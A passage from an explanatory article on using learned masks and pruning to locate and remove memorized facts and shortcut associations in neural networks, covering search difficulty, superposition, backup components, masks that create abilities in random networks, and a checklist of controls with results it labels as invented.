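When the researchers replaced feed-forward activations with those of an earlier copy of the model, recall of the wrong answers fell sharply, but performance on new sums hardly changed. The exceptions could therefore be removed, but this method requires a copy from before memorization, as does the method Zhu and colleagues use to patch contaminated models. Deleting the neurons would remove part of the addition computation along with the exceptions.

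These errors were also random and rare. Memorizing one wrong sum doesn't help a model solve other problems, whereas a model can use the shortcuts in the image and inference studies instead of a better method.

### Whether a fact is stored once

A fact, such as the name of Adam's mentor, can be the answer to one question and a step toward the answer to another. Removing the fact because it is memorized could therefore damage reasoning. The amount of damage depends on whether the model stores the fact once or separately for each use.

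Elhelo and colleagues, whose masks selected separate parts for the same fact when the question format changed, also followed facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B. If the model kept each fact in a single store, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in any other format it had already learned to handle. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, the fact wasn't retrievable in the other format by the expected point. The figure for a model with 32 billion parameters was 50.3%.

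Some of these failures may have a simpler cause. Recognizing the right answer in a list takes less knowledge than producing it, so a single, weakly stored fact could be enough for multiple choice but not for an open question. The results partly fit this explanation. Excluding transfer to true-or-false questions, facts that the model already knew through recognition formats transferred in 3% to 42% of cases, compared with 40% to 90% for facts it knew through formats that require producing the answer.

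The evidence shows that models use partly different components for different formats, but not that each format has its own complete copy of a fact. The parts selected by the masks could often restore an answer after the researchers removed the subject from the question, but only because the researchers copied in those parts' activations from the normal question. Other parts had already processed that question and could have retrieved the fact before the selected parts passed it on. The masks may therefore have found separate routes to the same stored fact. Elhelo and colleagues caution that other parameters may also contribute to a fact.

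Written reasoning used more of these components than direct answers did. On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the components for the format being tested reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% when it answered directly and by 12% to 30% with written reasoning. Removing the components for the most damaging of the other formats reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% with written reasoning. A mask can therefore appear harmless when the model answers directly and still damage its written reasoning.

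Training experiments likewise suggest that memorized facts can support reasoning. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that memorizing individual facts helped models answer reversed questions and combine facts. But memorizing finished answers can hinder reasoning. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), models trained on ten two-step questions for every one-step question never learned to combine facts. The researchers suspect that the models memorized the two-step answers first and then had too little capacity left for the individual facts.

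### Which associations a network can spare

An association seems removable when it replaces a computation, but seems to be part of the computation when later steps use it. A model can classify a bird by the water background instead of the bird's appearance, or rely on gender instead of profession in the biographies. It can also recall a memorized answer to a two-step question instead of working it out. By contrast, later steps use the separate facts behind that answer, the rules that narrow down a sum, and the first layer's guess about the next word.

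An association's position in the network is a less reliable guide. Truncation tended to help in late layers and hurt in early ones, which fits the results on bigrams. But the masks that reduced BERT's reliance on word overlap removed more weights from early layers than from late ones. The memorized sums are an awkward case, because they replace the right answer at the end but are stored in neurons that help produce that answer.

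A direct test would remove an association and measure performance on problems that the association can't answer. For bigrams, one could train a mask to stop a model from predicting "the" after "to", with a penalty whenever the model also stops predicting "Mary" in the sentence about John's book. If even the best such mask removed both predictions, that would be much stronger evidence that the model's use of context depends on its word-pair statistics than Chang and Bergen's deletion is.

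## Why a separating mask is hard to find and to verify

That test requires the best possible mask, and nobody can be sure of having found it. When a search fails, the network may have no separable parts, or the search may have missed them. Success is also hard to interpret, because the masked network can produce the right answers without revealing how the original network produced its answers.

### Too many masks to try

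The smaller language models that Mishra tested have 336 attention heads. Since a mask either keeps or removes each head, there are 2^336 possible masks, or about 10^101. The larger models have 784 heads and about 10^236 possible masks. One of the smaller models has 250,880 feed-forward neurons, and the number of possible masks over those neurons has more than 75,000 digits.

Researchers could test every pair of the 336 heads, since there are only 56,280. But Mishra removed 40 heads, and there are about 10^52 ways to choose 40. Search methods therefore simplify the problem, either by scoring each part separately and choosing by rank or by adjusting the whole mask at once with gradient descent, as in the basic recipe.

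Scoring each part separately ignores how parts interact. Suppose two heads can each supply a fact that the model needs, and either one is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear unimportant, and a method that prunes unimportant heads may delete both. Removing random sets of heads only partly helps. If each test removes 5% of the heads, about one test in 400 removes both, and Bair and colleagues, who used this approach, usually ran 100 or 200 tests.

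Gradient descent accounts for interactions, but it makes small improvements from a starting point, and the result depends on the settings. *Break It Down* tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and first masked layer for each network and subtask. The search took about 2,448 GPU hours.

The best reply is that a mask only has to pass the right tests, so the search doesn't have to find the best one. Partial searches clearly find something. When Mishra removed 40 heads from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, ranking them by their importance to the reasoning tokens left about half of the original 63% accuracy, compared with an accuracy of 1.2% when they were ranked by the size of their weights.

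Csordás and colleagues also tried their search on a network where they knew the answer. The network did two separate additions, and they copied the input and output weights of one addition to the other, so that both had to use the same hidden weights. The masks correctly showed almost complete sharing. A similar test with a planted separation would make negative results more informative, because a failed search means little if the method can't find a separation known to exist.

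### The network may have no separate parts

The double-addition network was easy to separate because each sum had its own inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues got a different result when they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with both operations sharing the same inputs and outputs and an extra input indicating which one to perform. They then learned a mask for each operation.

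Keeping only the weights in one mask made the operations look separate. Accuracy on the chosen operation stayed at 100%, and accuracy on the other fell to 3% or less. But removing the same weights from the full network usually damaged both:

| Network | Weights removed | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feed-forward | Those for multiplication | 20% | 17% |
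| Recurrent | Those for addition | 2% | 6% |
| Recurrent | Those for multiplication | 1% | 2% |

A subnetwork that does only one task can therefore contain weights that other tasks need. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. The researchers suggest that some of the shared weights may switch between operations.

Shortcuts resemble this case more than they resemble double addition. A bird and its background reach the classifier through the same pixels and affect the same two labels. This gives some reason to expect overlap, though the comparison is loose because the arithmetic network does one operation at a time, while the bird classifier can use both cues at once.

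Csordás and colleagues also studied SCAN, a data set in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They trained a recurrent network and a transformer on all kinds of commands, then learned masks from only some of them. In one version, the mask's training data included other verbs in combinations, but "jump" only on its own. The masked network's accuracy on combinations with "jump" dropped sharply. It should still have handled "jump twice" if the original network applied one general rule for "twice" to every verb. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump move.

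They conclude that the networks used weights specific to certain combinations instead of general rules. They found similar drops in a transformer on five kinds of math problem, including sorting and linear equations, when they learned the mask on easy problems and tested it on hard ones. However, the penalty on size could also explain the SCAN result. Weights that connect "jump" to a general rule are useless for the commands in the mask's training data, so the search removes them even if the rule is intact.

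*Break It Down* notes that these experiments did not look for a subnetwork that carries out a single operation, such as repeating a move. Its own experiments did, using picture puzzles. In one puzzle, three of four images show two shapes that touch, one inside the other, and the fourth breaks one of these conditions. The researchers trained a network to find the odd image, then learned a mask for "inside" that ignored contact. They tested the resulting subnetwork on puzzles that depended on each condition, then removed it from the full network and tested what remained.

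They repeated this with other pairs of conditions in two image networks, and with grammar in a small BERT. In all 16 comparisons, the subnetwork did significantly better on its own condition than on the other. Removing the subnetwork hurt its own condition significantly more than the other in only 8 of them. Each comparison used only three trained networks, so some real differences may have gone undetected. The pattern could also vary within one network. In one set of puzzles, a small subnetwork seemed to handle contact, while the weights for counting shapes were more spread out.

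These results are more favorable to masks than the arithmetic results, with two reservations. First, the researchers chose the search settings that separated the parts most clearly on validation puzzles. They measured the effect on other puzzles, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the figures show how separate the parts look under the most favorable settings. Second, a separate part may not contain a good solution. In the grammar tests, the subject was always the second word, so a subnetwork for "singular subject" could have checked that word without identifying the subject.

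The same difficulty arises with classifiers of photographs. Csordás and colleagues trained masks for these classifiers on data with one class left out, which removed the weights needed only for that class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a simple network and by almost 100% in a deeper one, while accuracy on the other classes changed little. With the airplane-specific weights removed, the simple network tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. Such a mask separates airplanes from the other classes, but the remaining weights may still respond to the background.

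### A mask can create an ability

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, learned masks over untrained networks. They gave each random weight a score, kept the top-scoring weights in each layer up to a fixed percentage, and adjusted only the scores. In a large untrained network, they found a subnetwork that matched the accuracy of a smaller trained network, ResNet-34, on ImageNet. The untrained network contained no knowledge of photographs, so all the learning must have happened during the mask search.

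They explain why such subnetworks should exist. Let q be the probability that a given random subnetwork happens to work, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none works is roughly

(1 − q)^S,

which approaches zero when S is much larger than 1/q. If a network had 10^101 possible masks and only one in 10^95 worked, one would expect about a million working masks. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights, so it is a guide rather than a proof for any particular network.

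*Slot Machines* (2021) describes a search that chooses one of several fixed random values for each connection. An ordinary mask resembles the special case where the only choices are one random value and zero. Choosing among fixed weights is evidently a form of training, since a small network classified 97.0% of handwritten digits correctly with two random values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

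Masking a random network also works for language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied a single random transformer layer several times in a row, with a different mask each time. On MNLI, the sentence-inference data used in the BERT experiments, this reached 91% of the accuracy of a trained RoBERTa-base. If that model scored about 87%, as it did in tests by Liu and colleagues, the masked random layer scored about 79%. This result relied on trained word embeddings, but even with random embeddings the method scored 29.45 on a German-to-English translation test, compared with 34.66 for a trained transformer.

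A good score from a masked network is therefore weak evidence about what the network could do before the search. One control is to repeat the search on an untrained copy. *Break It Down* did this for ten of its comparisons, and the table shows how often trained and untrained networks differed significantly:

| Test | Image network, 6 comparisons | BERT, 4 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the subnetwork | 0 | 3 |
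| Removing the subnetwork | 3 | 4 |

In the image network, the existence of a specialized subnetwork was therefore no sign that training had produced it. Removing the subnetwork was more informative. In the untrained image network, removal reduced performance on both conditions to the level of guessing, and in the untrained BERT it often left the network better at the subnetwork's own condition than at the other condition. The control could have been stricter, because the researchers reused the settings chosen for the trained networks instead of searching for the best ones for the untrained networks.

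Csordás and colleagues offer two replies to the worry that masks create abilities. The first is that they train their masks on part of the network's original data, where the easiest way to succeed is to keep what the network already does. This reply doesn't apply well to shortcut masks, because the search favors masks that change the network's answers to conflict examples.

Their second reply is a test that could also work for shortcut masks. They applied a learned mask to only the early layers or only the late ones, leaving the rest of the network unmasked. If the mask had built a new computation, the masked layers would probably not have worked with the unmasked ones, but accuracy usually dropped only a little. The exception was a very large double-addition network with its early layers masked, which may have combined several parallel routes to the answer.

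The risk also depends on the size of the parts. A mask over 336 heads contains 336 yes-or-no choices, which is too little information to specify a complicated new skill. A mask over the roughly 110 million weights of BERT-base contains about 330,000 times as many choices. Testing the method on an untrained network as a control therefore matters most for masks over single weights.

### Several masks can work equally well

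Even a real subnetwork may be one of many. If a network has ten copies of a computation and any one of them is enough, a mask works as long as it keeps at least one copy, and there are 1,023 such masks.

Researchers can look for this by repeating the search and comparing the masks. The usual measure divides the number of weights that both masks keep by the number that at least one keeps, so identical masks score 1. For pairs of classes in a simple image classifier, Csordás and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.93. *Break It Down* made three masks for each of two conditions in one image network. The masks for "inside" overlapped by 0.96 to 0.99 in every layer, but those for the number of shapes overlapped by only 0.13 to 0.52.

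High overlap between masks from repeated searches shows that the search is repeatable but not that only one mask works, since similar starting points can lead to the same mask each time. A stricter test is to exclude the weights that the first mask kept and search again. If the second search also succeeds, more than one set of weights in the network can do the task.

This matters a great deal for the claim that a network "reasons with" a particular set of weights, but less for building a more reliable classifier, where any mask that removes the shortcut and keeps the accuracy will do.

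### Shared neurons

Superposition can rule out a clean mask over neurons, because features that share neurons have overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons represent three features with the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2) and C = (−½, −√3/2),

and later layers measure each feature by how far the activation extends in its direction. Let B be the shortcut and C the core feature. Deleting the first neuron weakens both equally, to three-quarters of their original strength. Deleting the second reduces both to a quarter and makes them impossible to tell apart. No mask over the two neurons removes B and keeps C.

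Removing direction B from the activations works better. It eliminates the shortcut and leaves C at three-quarters of its strength, but it also weakens A, which may have nothing to do with the task. A change of coordinates completely separated the features in the two-unit network at the beginning, but no change of coordinates can separate these three, because three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular.

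Sparse autoencoders, like those Marks and colleagues used for gender in biographies, can help with this problem because they provide many more units than there are neurons. Masking single weights can also help. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires that several computations share, though each computation may use different weights into and out of them. Neither method guarantees a clean separation, and a mask over weights is more likely to create an ability that the network didn't already have.

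### Backup parts and the method of removal

When a researcher removes a part of a network, other parts may perform the same function. Some of these backups were already active, while others change in response to the removal, because later layers take the output of earlier layers as input and may contribute more when some of it is missing.

In the double-addition experiments, Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden weights that a mask had selected for one sum but restored all the weights in the input and output layers. Accuracy was still about 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights had been removed. When they kept only the input and output weights that the ordinary masks had selected, accuracy on that sum was between 7% and 42%. They suggest that the network contained several subnetworks that could each do the sum, but they don't know why the result depended so much on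 the input and output layers.

When a part is removed, backups elsewhere in the network can do its job, which makes the part look unimportant even though the network normally relies on it. Backups can also carry a shortcut after a mask has removed its main route. Testing the masked network on conflict examples shows whether the shortcut still affects its answers, and removing several suspected parts together can expose the backups. Training may affect how many backups a network has. *Break It Down* avoided dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, because dropout makes networks more robust to the removal of parts.

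Batch normalization layers, which many image networks contain, can also make a mask seem to destroy an ability when it has only upset the scaling of activations. These layers rescale activations using averages recorded during training, and those averages no longer fit once a mask has removed many weights. *Break It Down* replaced these layers before training its networks. For a finished network, researchers could recalculate the averages after masking and see whether the ability returns.

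### How to check a claimed mask

Suppose someone claims that removing 40 of a language model's 336 heads makes it judge inferences by syntax instead of word overlap. On conflict examples, where the right answer is "no", accuracy rises from 30% to 60%. On ordinary examples, where it is "yes", accuracy falls from 95% to 92%. The table lists checks with invented results:

| Check | Invented result | What it suggests |
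|---|---|---|
| 20 random masks that each remove 40 heads | 27% to 41% on conflict examples | The choice of heads matters |
| The same search on an untrained copy | About 50% on both kinds of example | The search did not build the ability from nothing |
| Full model, made to answer "no" more often until ordinary accuracy is also 92% | 45% on conflict examples | Half of the gain may be a change of preference |
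| Conflict examples that played no part in choosing settings | 57% | Choosing the best settings added little |
| Sentence patterns absent from the search | 48% with the mask, 44% with more "no" answers | The mask hardly favors syntax in general |
| A negation shortcut absent from the search | 50% before and after masking | The mask affects only word overlap |
| Answers the scoring program can't read | 2% before and after masking | Formatting doesn't explain the gain |
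| Five searches with different samples | 46% to 61% on conflict examples | The reported result was near the top of the range |
| Full model with worked examples in the prompt | 58% on conflict examples | A prompt does about as well |
| Fine-tuning on the examples used in the search | 80% on conflict examples | The examples can teach more than the mask uses |

Removing weights at random can change how a network uses a shortcut. Le and colleagues show this with points in two crescent shapes, where horizontal position alone nearly determines the class. An ordinary network drew an almost vertical boundary, while a network trained and tested with a random half of its weights removed drew a curved one that depended less on the shortcut. As with LASER, a strict control would keep the best of many random masks.

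If the size penalty is too weak, the mask keeps weights it doesn't need and separate parts appear to overlap, while too strong a penalty makes the search delete essential weights. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty by learning a mask for the whole task. They raised it until accuracy began to fall, then lowered it until the masked network kept, for example, more than 95% of its original accuracy. It also helps to test masks of several sizes, because Mishra found that accuracy can stay high as heads are removed and then collapse suddenly.

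Accuracy is a safer measure than loss on ordinary text or written reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model where Mishra's answer-token ranking lowered accuracy by 20.5 points, it still gave a lower loss on reasoning text than the reasoning-token ranking did. Mishra ran only three samples on models of this size, which is too few. In the other model, the reasoning-token ranking's advantage was −7.2 points in one sample, 22.8 in another and −18.8 in the third, so a single sample could have favored either ranking.

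In the invented example, the results support the claim that the 40 heads help the model use word overlap. They give little evidence that the model now judges by syntax, because the mask barely beats a simple change of preference on new sentence patterns. Someone who only needed better answers could use the prompt, or fine-tune the model if they had enough conflict examples.
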